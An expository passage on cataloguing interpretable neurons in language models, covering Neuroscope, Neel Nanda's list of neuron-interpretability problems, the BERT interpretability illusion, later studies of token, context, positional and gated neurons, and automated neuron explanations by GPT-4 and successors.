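# Cataloguing interpretable neurons in language models with Neuroscope

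## Neuroscope and Nanda's list of problems, 2022 to January 2023

Neuroscope is a website with a page for every neuron in 25 language models. Each page shows the 20 texts, out of a corpus of billions of words, on which that neuron reaches its highest values. Neel Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (reverse engineering neural networks into algorithms that people can follow), built the site in 2022. In January 2023 he published an accompanying list of 62 research problems as the last part of his sequence *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Most of the problems consist of looking through neurons, guessing what one responds to, and testing the guess.

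### What a neuron does

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, usually with the preceding space attached, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. At every token position the model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block then processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by a matrix called the unembedding to give every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. MLP blocks hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, and in early 2023 researchers knew little about how they worked.

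A neuron, in Nanda's usage, is one element of the MLP block's hidden layer, taken after the activation function. Two vectors belong to it, w_in and w_out, and both are directions in the residual stream. The neuron measures how far the residual stream r points along w_in, passes that number through the activation function Act, and adds the corresponding amount of w_out:

r → r + Act(w_in · r) × w_out

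The block's output is the sum of what its neurons add. The formula leaves out a constant bias and a rescaling step. GPT-2's activation function, GELU, leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones almost to zero, so a neuron adds about three times w_out when w_in · r is 3 and almost nothing when it is −3. Many of the Neuroscope models instead use SoLU, a function meant to make neurons easier to interpret. With SoLU, a neuron's value also depends on the inputs to the other neurons in its layer, so the formula is only approximate.

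Nanda used the phrase "ice cream" to sketch what an MLP block could do in theory, though he said he had little data to support the idea. Either word alone can mean something quite different, so a model benefits from a neuron that fires only on the pair. The neuron's w_in could be the sum of two directions, one for "the previous token is ice" and one for "the current token is cream", with a threshold that neither reaches alone. Its w_out could raise the logits of "sundae", "parlour" and "cone" at once, since one neuron can do every job that depends on the same input.

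A feature is a property of the text that the model represents, such as "the current token is cream". Researchers tentatively assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations. If each also had its own neuron, one could interpret a model by examining its neurons one by one. Some neurons do seem monosemantic, meaning that they respond to one feature, but many are polysemantic and respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This overlap causes interference, meaning that when one feature is present, others with overlapping directions also appear faintly present. Experiments on toy models, which *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) took as its starting point, suggest that the most common and important features get dedicated neurons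 while the many rarer ones share neurons. If full-sized models behave the same way, a catalogue of single neurons will work best for common features and miss many of the rarer ones.

### Twenty texts per neuron

The method behind the site is simple but takes a lot of computation. It involves running a model over a large corpus, recording every neuron's activation at every token, and keeping the texts in which each neuron reached its highest activations, called its maximum activating examples. *DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023), which presents a later tool that republished Neuroscope's data, describes how Nanda applied this method. The 25 models are four sizes of GPT-2, three Pythia models, and a range of Nanda's own small SoLU and GELU models. The corpus depended on each model's training data. Some models ran over 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Others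 ran over 2 billion tokens of the Pile, which mixes many smaller collections, or over 1.4 billion tokens of web text from the C4 dataset plus 0.3 billion of Python code. *DeepDecipher* gives the length of each stored text as 1,024 tokens.

Nanda's example of a page is neuron 456 in a one-layer SoLU model. It fires on " the" after " love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. Since the model predicts from left to right, only the text up to the peak can have caused it. The neuron might still fire only in a crafts setting, on "love the" anywhere, or just as strongly on "adore the", which is rarer.

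Nanda thought a consistent pattern in the top texts on a neuron's page was fairly good evidence that the model represents the feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it, but no evidence that the neuron represents only that feature. He called the method "somewhat unreliable but useful".

### The interpretability illusion

Much of that caution goes back to an experiment on BERT, a Google model that represents sentences as vectors. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) fed it 624,712 sentences from four collections: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and online novels. BERT's final layer produced a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. The researchers call each coordinate of this vector a neuron, but these are entries in the layer's output, not MLP neurons in Nanda's sense.

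Coordinate 221 became the standard example. Its top sentences from the Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia opened with a date and reported an event, such as a pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. Those from the novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase or a pocket. A researcher who had looked at only one of the collections would have formed a clear but wrong account of the coordinate.

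To see how general this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had pairs of annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of the 25 sets that came from single coordinates, but in only 4 of the 29 random sets. When the sentences were the top ten along a random direction in BERT's space, they found patterns in 27 of 33 sets, about as often as for single coordinates. A random direction is unlikely to be a unit of meaning, so an obvious theme in ten sentences does not show that the coordinate behind them is special. Across the four collections, a coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

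This happens partly because each collection occupies its own region of BERT's space, so the highest points along a given direction come from a different region each time. A linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so when one sentence ranks at the top, its neighbours tend to rank highly too. The theme they share may come from the neighbourhood and have little to do with the direction. People also see patterns readily. The most generous annotator recorded 1.6 patterns per direction and the strictest 0.56.

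Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five bands by activation and counted how often common words appeared in each. Within a single collection, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the bands for 23 to 30 percent of coordinate–word pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. The steady trend held in all four collections for only about 2 percent of pairs, still far more than expected by chance. They did not conclude that BERT's directions are meaningless, but they advised testing every interpretation on several datasets.

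Nanda thought the paper was excellent but explained the result differently. In his view, each feature has a direction with some component along the neuron, larger for some features than for others. A dataset contains only some of the features, so the top texts show whichever of those has the largest component. If he is right, all three patterns for coordinate 221 may be real features and the coordinate is polysemantic, whereas if the neighbourhood explanation is right, some of the patterns are by-products of how BERT groups sentences. The result for random directions does not decide between the two explanations, because a random direction would also have some component along many features.

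To illustrate Nanda's account with invented numbers, suppose a neuron weights feature A by 3 and feature B by 2, each feature is either present or absent, and the two never occur together. The neuron's value is then about 3 on A and about 2 on B. If A occurs in 1,000 of a million texts and B in 50,000, all 20 top texts show A, although B accounts for 98 percent of the texts on which the neuron fires. If every text with A were removed, all 20 would show B. The page shows a mixture only if A occurs in between 1 and 19 texts, and only then would a reader suspect that the neuron responds to two features.

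The same numbers show the limits of Nanda's suggested remedy, taking the top texts from the kind of data the model learned from. Neuroscope does this, which keeps an unusual corpus from making a minor feature look more important than it is, but it doesn't help reveal B where A is common. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) faced the same limit with neurons that promote one particular next token. It took its top texts from the Pile, and each set drew on at least two of the Pile's component collections, which makes a shared pattern harder to attribute to the source. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise for a neuron that peaks only in one kind of text.

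### Testing a guess

A Neuroscope user's guess about what a neuron responds to may be too broad, such as "cutlery" for a neuron that responds to forks, or too narrow, such as "romance novels" for a neuron that responds to fiction, when most of the fiction in the corpus was romance. For both problems, Nanda suggests loading the model into an interactive version of the site and typing in new text to try to prove the guess false. The user writes some texts that should activate the neuron and similar ones that should not. For neuron 456, one might try "adore the", "love a", and "love the" in a legal contract.

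The next step is to edit a text that activates the neuron and see what the activation depends on. One can swap each token in turn for a random one, insert random tokens, replace words with synonyms or opposites, or keep only the last k tokens and lower k until the activation drops. If neuron 456 fires at full strength on the two tokens " love the" alone, then the crafts blogs activate it only because people write that phrase there.

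Edits to the text need to account for how the model splits it into tokens. GPT-style models may split "Eiffel Tower" into " E", "iff", "el" and " Tower". Even if deleting "Eiffel" stops an Eiffel Tower neuron from firing and deleting everything before it has no effect, the neuron could be responding without using "el", and only a token-level edit would reveal this. A small change in spelling or spacing can also change the split. For example, " Claire" may be one token with a space in front and two, "Cl" and "aire", without it. Nanda recommends converting the text into a list of tokens, editing the list, and checking that each item is still a single token.

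The evidence so far concerns only the neuron's inputs. Its output is always a multiple of w_out, so multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix shows which logits the neuron raises. A neuron for base64, a scheme that encodes data as strings of letters and digits, should raise the logits of tokens that occur in such strings. This method works best in the last layer, where no later layers process the output, and tolerably in the layers just before it. It misses neurons that work by suppressing wrong tokens and neurons that change the overall size of the residual stream. A neuron that raises the right token may also have other functions, because later layers may use the same output for something else.

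Ablation tests whether the neuron affects the model's predictions. A researcher takes a text where the supposed feature should help, sets the neuron's value to zero or replaces it with its value from an unrelated prompt, and measures how much worse the predictions get. Multiplying the neuron's value by the gradient of the loss gives a quick estimate of the same effect.

If a program can recognise the feature, one can also compare the neuron's value with the presence of the feature across thousands of texts. For example, a search pattern can find dates or phone numbers, and a parser can find parts of Python code. This check is the most likely to expose the invented neuron above, because it would find tens of thousands of texts on which the neuron fires and A is absent.

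### The 62 problems

In the post, Nanda said he did not expect projects of this kind to achieve his ultimate goal of rigorous reverse engineering, but he gave other reasons for doing them. Knowing which features a model contains would give researchers better intuitions about what models compute, and for that purpose it hardly matters whether a feature sits in one neuron or many. Once someone had found and checked a feature, a later project could work out the mechanism behind it. Some of the open questions were about neurons themselves: how often they are monosemantic, whether they remain so below their highest activations, and whether some do housekeeping unrelated to features. He also thought that looking at neurons was an easy and enjoyable way into the field.

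The ratings reflect that last aim. A beginner with some preparation could finish an A problem in a few days to two weeks. A B problem takes at least several weeks, and a C problem could fill an internship of two or three months. No problem on this list is rated D, the grade for ambitious ideas that need planning first. Of the 62 problems, 23 are rated A, one is rated C, and the rest are rated B or fall between grades. Jay Bailey's *spreadsheet for 200 concrete problems in interpretability* numbered the problems before the posts did, and its numbers often differ from Nanda's by one. The numbers here are from the post.

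Problems 9.1 to 9.12 are about exploring the Neuroscope website. The first is to look at random neurons and test any apparent patterns. Problems 9.8 and 9.9 are to find neurons whose obvious explanation is wrong, with the correct one being simpler in 9.8 and more complicated in 9.9. Problem 9.10 is to compare the logits a neuron raises with the pattern in the texts that activate it most.

In the largest group, 9.13 to 9.38, the researcher starts with a feature and looks for a neuron that matches it. The candidate features include the start of a line, the depth of nested brackets in Python (9.17), and the token "die", which means different things in German, Dutch and Afrikaans (9.22). Problem 9.24 concerns neurons whose w_in and w_out point in nearly opposite directions, and so might erase information that the model no longer needs. Problem 9.34 is to find the longest sequence of tokens that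 a single neuron tracks, where a sequence counts only if the activation drops when its first token is missing.

Problems 9.39 to 9.55, the "curiosities about neurons", are mostly questions of measurement. Problem 9.39 is whether a neuron is also the most active one on the texts that are its top examples, and 9.44 is whether any neuron is monosemantic over its whole range of values. Nanda had trained pairs of small models, one with GELU and one with SoLU, from identical starting weights and on data in the same order. Problem 9.53 is to find out whether the neurons in one model of a pair correspond to those in the other.

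Problems 9.56 to 9.62 cover various topics, and two of them address the weakness of top examples. Problem 9.58 is to reproduce the BERT illusion on Nanda's SoLU models by comparing each neuron's top texts from the web with its top texts from Python code. Problem 9.62 is to look at about 1,000 top texts instead of 20 and check whether a neuron has bands of activation within which it responds to one thing. The invented neuron would have two such bands, at activations of 3 and 2. Problem 9.57, the only one in this group rated C, is to repeat on a text-generating model an earlier study that located neurons involved in recalling facts.

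By July 2024 Nanda had added a note to the introduction in which he called the sequence fairly out of date and no longer recommended it as a guide to what was worth working on. He gave sparse autoencoders as an example of what it lacked. These are networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), which Nanda co-authored, is a newer survey of the field's unsolved problems.

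## Searching for the listed kinds of neuron, 2023 to early 2026

Many of the kinds of neuron on Nanda's list come from *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a paper he helped write while at the AI company Anthropic. The paper introduced SoLU, the activation function of many Neuroscope models, and described neurons found in models that used it. Researchers later searched more neurons with stricter tests. They found most of the listed kinds, but many of the neurons also responded to things that did not appear in their top texts.

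### The SoLU experiment

SoLU multiplies each number in a layer by a weight from softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the largest:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature in one neuron therefore passes through, while a feature spread over several neurons gets weaker. This was meant to push features onto single neurons during training.

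To see whether this worked, some of the researchers judged 60 neurons from each of five SoLU models of different sizes, and 60 from an ordinary model of each size. They looked at the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, typically 20, for one or two minutes without knowing which model the neuron came from. A neuron counted as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models of up to 40 layers, about 35 percent of the ordinary models' neurons were interpretable, compared with about 60 percent of the SoLU models'. At 64 layers, the share increased only from 33 percent in the ordinary model to 42 percent in the SoLU model.

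Nanda's caution about top texts also applied to this result. The judges saw only the strongest activations, so a neuron could pass while responding weakly to many other things.

The models' design gave another reason to doubt the neurons' purity. With SoLU alone, a model performed only as well as an ordinary one 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a step after SoLU that rescales the layer's activations to a standard size. They suspected that this step restores the spread-out features that SoLU had shrunk, so that those features remain in the model but are hidden in small activations. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand texts for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". Far more of its weak activations were unrelated to either word after the rescaling than before it. The researchers later added a note to the paper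 saying that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their top texts.

### Words split into tokens

The SoLU models have different kinds of neuron at different depths. In early layers, detokenization neurons respond to a word or phrase that spans several tokens. One fires on "ing" when the previous token is "Trend", marking the word "Trending". In late layers, retokenization neurons help the model output such words. One fires on "st" and raises the logit of "rag", which helps produce "stragglers" from the tokens "st", "rag" and "glers".

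A neuron that has learned a common pair of tokens can easily look like a retokenization neuron. The token "ies" is a good guess after " n" and "app", even if nothing earlier suggested "nappies". Nanda's test is to change the words before " n" and see whether the activation changes. Elhage and colleagues called their account of retokenization neurons exploratory, and the larger searches that followed did not treat them as a separate kind.

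*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* used sparse probing to study detokenization neurons more closely. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether a text has some feature. The paper limited each probe to k neurons and lowered k from 256 to 1. If a probe still works with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the feature, at least on the test data. The study covered more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. This work is close to problem 9.35, which is to train linear probes for the listed features.

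The features included 21 two-word phrases, such as "social security" and "prime factors", whose words mean something different separately. The probes had to distinguish each phrase from pairs that shared only one of its words. For every phrase, many individual neurons did this almost perfectly. However, the same neurons also fired on a great variety of unrelated phrases when tested on a much wider range of text.

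The Neuroscope page for one neuron in the smallest model could be badly misleading. The neuron responds to "prime factors" among many other phrases, but in a run over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 top texts had it firing on the "he" of German words that begin with "Schönhe". A reader of those 20 texts would have taken it for a detector of one German word stem.

The model can still pick out "social security" by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer all fire on it, and each also fires on various other phrases. The neurons share few of these other phrases, so the sum of their activations is high for "social security" and lower for almost everything else. The researchers believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model. The finding also answers problem 9.46, which is to find a feature represented by several neurons.

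### Context neurons

A context neuron fires on most tokens of a certain type of text, such as French or Python code. Elhage and colleagues found one for base64 in a one-layer model. In such a model, a neuron can affect the output only by changing the logits directly, so they could compare the texts that activated it most with its whole effect on the output. The neuron raised the logits of tokens from random mixed-case strings and lowered those of common English words.

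To find more of these, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* averaged each neuron's activations over a whole passage and trained probes to predict the passage's language or source. It found neurons for French, the programming language Go, and US patent documents, among others. Many programming languages use the word "return", but one neuron in the one-billion-parameter model fires on it only in Go code.

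The researchers then set individual context neurons to zero. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, removing the French neuron raised the prediction loss on French passages by 8 percent on average and hardly changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, which has about 524,000 neurons, removing one raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

These neurons are candidates for problem 9.44, which is to find a neuron that is monosemantic over its whole range. Proving that a neuron qualifies is hard because the exact feature is often unclear. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text, and many of the code neurons don't fire inside comments. A neuron can also score well on a test and still have a second meaning. One that seemed to detect the titles of arXiv papers scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses. But fewer than half of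 its activations were on titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test data to lower the score.

### Words with several meanings

Disambiguation neurons each respond to a token in only one of its uses. Problem 9.22 gives the example of the token "die", based on three neurons in the SoLU models, one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Other neurons respond to "<" only in Python, only in chat logs, or only in web markup.

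Problem 9.23 is to find separate features for the different meanings of an English word, such as "bat". Garde and colleagues looked for such features for "apple" in a six-layer SoLU model from Neuroscope. They used Neuron to Graph, which replaces tokens in the texts that most activate a neuron and records which tokens the activation depends on. Of the eight neurons that responded to "apple", five were about the company, two were about the fruit, and one was ambiguous.

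This suggests that the model separates the two meanings. But the graphs came only from texts with high activations, so a "company" neuron might also respond more weakly to the fruit.

### Token detectors and neurons that recur

The ReLU activation function sets every negative input to exactly zero, so a neuron that uses it is either on or off. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) used this to count every activation in Meta's OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it was on at least 95 percent of the times each of those tokens appeared.

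The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. Most detected variants of one word, such as "school", "Schools" and "schooling". Because the definition counts weak activations as well as strong ones, this is better evidence for problem 9.44 than any set of top texts, but only for very simple features. The detectors were in the first half of the network, which also had many "dead" neurons that never activated in over 20 million tokens. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 percent of neurons were dead. Some may respond to patterns too rare to have appeared in those tokens.

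Another way to find meaningful neurons is to look for ones that recur across separately trained models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five different sets of random starting weights. They correlated each neuron's activations over 100 million tokens with those of every neuron in the other models, and kept the highest correlation from each model. They averaged these correlations and subtracted the highest correlation with random mixtures of neurons. They called a neuron universal if the result was above 0.5.

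Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 medium model, or about 1.3 percent, counted as universal. The share was about 4 percent in GPT-2 small and about 1 percent in Pythia-160M. Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation. The most common kind responded to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters had a neuron that fired most on the letter itself and less on tokens beginning with it. Others responded to the previous token, to a grammatical property such as negation, or to a topic or region such as Canada.

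Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a model does, a view that researchers challenged in 2026. Gurnee's result is less informative about problem 9.53, which concerns Nanda's paired GELU and SoLU models. The GPT-2 models differed in starting weights, while Nanda's differ in activation function, so his pairs could match much better or much worse.

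### Positional neurons

Some neurons respond to a token's position in the text (problem 9.33). Voita and colleagues looked for them by measuring how much a token's position reveals about whether a neuron is on. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons switch on and off in regular bands of positions. The bands are offset so that together the ten neurons cover every position. Larger models have no neurons with such bands and rely on less precise signals, such as whether a token comes before or after a certain point.

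Nanda had warned that a neuron that responds to the openings of documents may look positional, because the first tokens of a text are usually the opening of a document. He suggested starting the input at a random point in a document. Voita and colleagues instead compared encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and code, and found the same strongest patterns in all three. A response to particular content is very unlikely to produce the same patterns in such different texts, especially bands that recur deep into a text. Gurnee and colleagues found similar neurons in the first three layers of GPT-2.

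### Neurons that suppress tokens

The residual stream at each position represents the current token at first and a prediction of the next token by the end. Voita and colleagues found that token detectors help remove the information about the current token. For more than 80 percent of them, w_out points away from the token that activates them. For example, a neuron that detects "weather" lowers the score of "weather" and raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions", which often follow it.

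Problem 9.50 concerns neurons that systematically lower the logit of the correct next token. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied each neuron's w_out by the unembedding matrix and looked for neurons that strongly affect a small, related set of tokens. Neurons that raise the logits of such a set become increasingly common from about halfway through the network, but at the very end many more neurons lower them. A neuron that lowers the logits of years fires far more often when the next token is a year, so it often lowers the logit of the correct token.

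They suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain. Some neurons raise the logits of years and others lower them, and if each makes its own errors, their combined effect gives a better estimate than any single neuron. This hypothesis fits the pattern of activations.

They also found a neuron of a type that Nanda had said this method would miss. Neuron 945 in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has large weights but barely changes any logit directly. When the researchers set its activation to high values, the residual stream grew, and the model's final rescaling step shrank the part that determines the logits. The ranking of candidate tokens stayed mostly the same, but the prediction became less certain.

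### Signal boosting, memory management and gated neurons

Problems 9.24 and 9.25 start from a neuron's weights. In 9.24, the neuron's w_in and w_out point in nearly opposite directions, and Nanda called its job memory management. In 9.25, the two vectors point the same way, so the neuron adds more of what it detects. He called this signal boosting, because the residual stream grows from layer to layer and an important feature might otherwise become a shrinking part of it. The usual measure of how well the two vectors align is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite directions.

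Gurnee and colleagues found that in almost all the GPT-2 neurons that fire very often, w_in and w_out point in nearly opposite directions. Most of these neurons are in the first quarter of the network. They listed this among the results they could not explain.

Most recent models use gated neurons, which read the residual stream r twice, through w_in and through a third vector, w_gate:

r → r + Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r) × w_out

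Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)) has nearly the same shape as GELU, with a dip to about −0.28 when z is a little below −1. The two readings can each be positive or negative, which gives four combinations of signs, and the neuron can add w_out or subtract it.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025) compared the three vectors in 12 gated models in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, also titled *Weakening neurons*. They counted two directions as similar if their cosine was above 0.5 or below −0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, a quarter of all neurons wrote along a direction that they also read, as did up to half of the neurons in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these were of one type, in which w_out resembles w_in while w_gate points elsewhere. Such a neuron strengthens the component of its input along w_in, but only when the gate is open.

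In all 12 models, the typical cosine similarity between a neuron's w_in and w_out was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the final layers. In GPT-2, the neurons whose w_in and w_out point in opposite directions were mostly in the earlier layers, so the location of these neurons depends on the type of model.

The same weights cast some doubt on signal boosting as an explanation. Few of the cosines are close to 1, so the neurons rarely just repeat what they read. Gerstner and Schütze think that many add related information, such as something about Dublin when the text mentions Ireland, and that this helps the model recall facts. They left the ablations that would test this for later work. To see what such neurons respond to, they examined six near the end of OLMo-7B, but they chose these for their clear effect on particular tokens, so the six can't show what is typical. One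 boosts "review" where a review is about to begin, such as at the line break after the description of an e-book.

### GLUScope and the "again" neuron

Neuroscope shows only a neuron's highest activations, which leaves out much of what a gated neuron does. In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) presented a successor that stores 16 top texts for each of the four sign combinations and how often each combination occurs. They released data on every neuron in OLMo-7B and web pages for a few of them.

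Neuron 31.9634, in the model's last layer, shows why the combinations matter. Its w_out points towards "again", and both w_gate and w_in point away from it. The weights therefore mark it as a memory-management neuron, and because its two readings are so similar, one would expect them usually to have the same sign. More often they differ:

| w_gate · r | w_in · r | Effect on "again" | Share of activations | Most extreme value | Pattern in the top texts |
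|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | raises it | about 15% together with − + | 3.48 | none obvious |
| + | − | lowers it | 67.7% | −5.12 | next token is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| − | + | lowers it slightly | about 15% together with + + | small | none obvious |
| − | − | raises it slightly | 17.3% | 1.58 | "again" is often the next token, or a plausible one |

Only the last row is easy to interpret. Its activations often fall on "once", where "again" would complete "once again". None of them exceeds 1.58, so a list of the neuron's highest activations would be full of texts from the first row, such as one where the neuron fires on "door" before "often".

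As an example with invented numbers, suppose w_in · r is −4. If w_gate · r is 1, Swish gives 0.73 and the neuron's value is about −2.9, which makes "again" less likely. If w_gate · r is −1, meaning that the model already weakly predicts "again", Swish gives −0.27 and the value is about 1.1, which makes "again" more likely. If w_gate · r is −8, meaning that the model already strongly predicts "again", Swish is almost zero and the neuron has almost no effect.

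If the neuron used ReLU instead of Swish, its gate would be zero in both of the last two cases and it could not do this. This is relevant to problem 9.45, which is to find a feature that a model computes with GELU in a way that ReLU could not. Gerstner and Schütze believed they were the first to show that the negative part of such a function can matter. They did not measure how much worse the model's predictions would be without it.

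GLUScope is more likely than Neuroscope to miss rare features, because it uses about 20 million tokens of text rather than billions. It also shows only the top texts within each sign combination, so the interpretability illusion can still arise.

### Which problems remain open

Problems 9.33 and 9.46 have clear answers. Several others have partial ones:

| Problem | What is still missing |
|---|---|
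| 9.23, words with several meanings | a test of the "apple" neurons on new sentences |
| 9.24 and 9.25, opposite or matching w_in and w_out | top texts for a representative sample of neurons |
| 9.35, probes for the listed features | many of the finer features, such as the uses of a colon in Python |
| 9.44, monosemantic over the whole range | a convincing case for a feature more complex than a word |
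| 9.45, use of GELU's negative part | an ablation showing that predictions depend on it |
| 9.47, removing neurons that share a feature | ablation of a whole group, such as the "social security" neurons |
| 9.50, suppressing the correct token | a causal test of the averaging explanation |

Three problems appear to have no published answer. No one seems to have compared Nanda's paired GELU and SoLU models neuron by neuron (9.53), identified neurons that clean up the interference from superposition (9.26), or found the longest sequence that a single neuron tracks (9.34). Voita and colleagues counted detectors for sequences of up to three tokens, but they were not trying to find the longest.

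## Automated explanations and the move to feature catalogues, 2023 to mid-2026

Neuroscope left its readers to explain the neurons, and they could never have covered every one. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 in total. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (May 2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. They released the explanations, each with a score for how well it predicted the neuron's activations.

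### Explaining, simulating and scoring

First, GPT-4 reads a neuron's top texts and writes a short phrase describing what the neuron responds to. *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) reports that OpenAI ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through the model and gave GPT-4 the five with the highest activations, listing each token next to its activation. Next, GPT-4 simulates the neuron by predicting a value from 0 to 10 for every token in some new texts, using the explanation but not the real activations. Finally, the researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This simulation score is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly with the real activations, and about 0 if they are no better than guesses.

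Most neurons fire rarely, so a few random texts may contain no activations to predict. OpenAI therefore scored each explanation on ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random.

A high score shows that an explanation matches the neuron's activations, but not that it captures what the neuron does in the model. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe a stricter test that OpenAI also tried. OpenAI replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running, and measured how much the model's predictions changed. It divided this by the change from fixing the neuron at its average value, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 0 means that the simulation did no better than the average value. The test takes too much computation to run on every neuron, so OpenAI mostly relied on the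 correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

The vast majority of the explanations scored poorly, with an average of about 0.15. Over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of the neurons described by these explanations not very interesting. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. They rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them.

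A low score can mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that the neuron has no single pattern. To separate the two, OpenAI looked for directions in layer 10 that GPT-4 could explain well. The researchers started with a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it and simulate its activations, adjusted the direction to fit the simulation better, and repeated the process. The resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. GPT-4 could evidently describe some patterns in the layer well, but few of them matched a single neuron. The comparison favors the directions because the procedure tuned them to raise this score, and it does not show that the model uses them.

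The prompt's format mattered less. Lee and colleagues replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with plain text followed by the most active tokens, which cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. When the weaker GPT-3.5 wrote the explanations, the new format raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, the format made no significant difference.

### An audit of the best explanations

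Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that they counted as scoring at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed words and phrases that fitted each explanation and put them into sentences. The neurons fired on 64 percent of these (a precision of 0.64). A neuron labelled "days of the week", for example, fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". The researchers also searched a large corpus for text that made each neuron fire, and the explanations covered only half of it (a recall of 0.50).

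The recall figure is harsh because it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only the texts that activated each neuron most strongly, and neurons often respond weakly to unrelated things. The precision figure is harder to excuse, because a neuron for days of the week, for example, should activate on the word "Thursday".

Huang and colleagues used an example to show how such errors escape the simulation score. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000" and GPT-4 explains it as "the years 2000 and 2001". The five top texts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. The mistake shows up only if one of the five random texts contains "2001". If 0.1 percent of texts do, the chance of that is

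1 − 0.999⁵ ≈ 0.005

or about 0.5 percent. The other 99.5 percent of the time, the explanation can get a perfect score. The audit would catch the mistake at once, because about half of its test sentences would contain "2001", giving a precision of 0.5.

They also tested whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way the explanations imply. Suppose a neuron represents the year in "The year after 2023 is". If its value is replaced with the one it has in "The year after 2000 is", the model should answer 2001. The researchers ran such tests on numbers, verbs, time expressions and places, swapping the values of larger and larger groups of neurons. Swapping neurons chosen by their explanations changed the answers about as often as swapping randomly chosen ones, except on a number task, where it changed them somewhat more often. Swapping neurons chosen because their activations tracked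 the relevant tokens changed the answers far more often than either. The layer therefore contained the information, but the explanations were poor at identifying which neurons held it. Swapping a single neuron never changed the model's answer in any of the tasks.

Some explanations were too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent of OpenAI's explanations contained the phrase "related to", and one read "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count.

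### Every neuron in Llama

The research organisation Transluce addressed vague descriptions by having a model write many for each neuron and keeping the best. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, described all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. They first had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons. They scored the candidates with a simulator they had fine-tuned for the purpose, then trained GPT-4o-mini further on the best ones. The retrained model wrote 25 candidates for every neuron, and the simulator picked the best.

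For one neuron, a candidate description about "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Each neuron got separate descriptions for its positive and negative activations, because Llama's neurons are gated and can take negative values. One neuron has its most negative activations on texts about places like Portland and Puget Sound, and its most positive on texts that mention the east coast or the "eastern Sierra".

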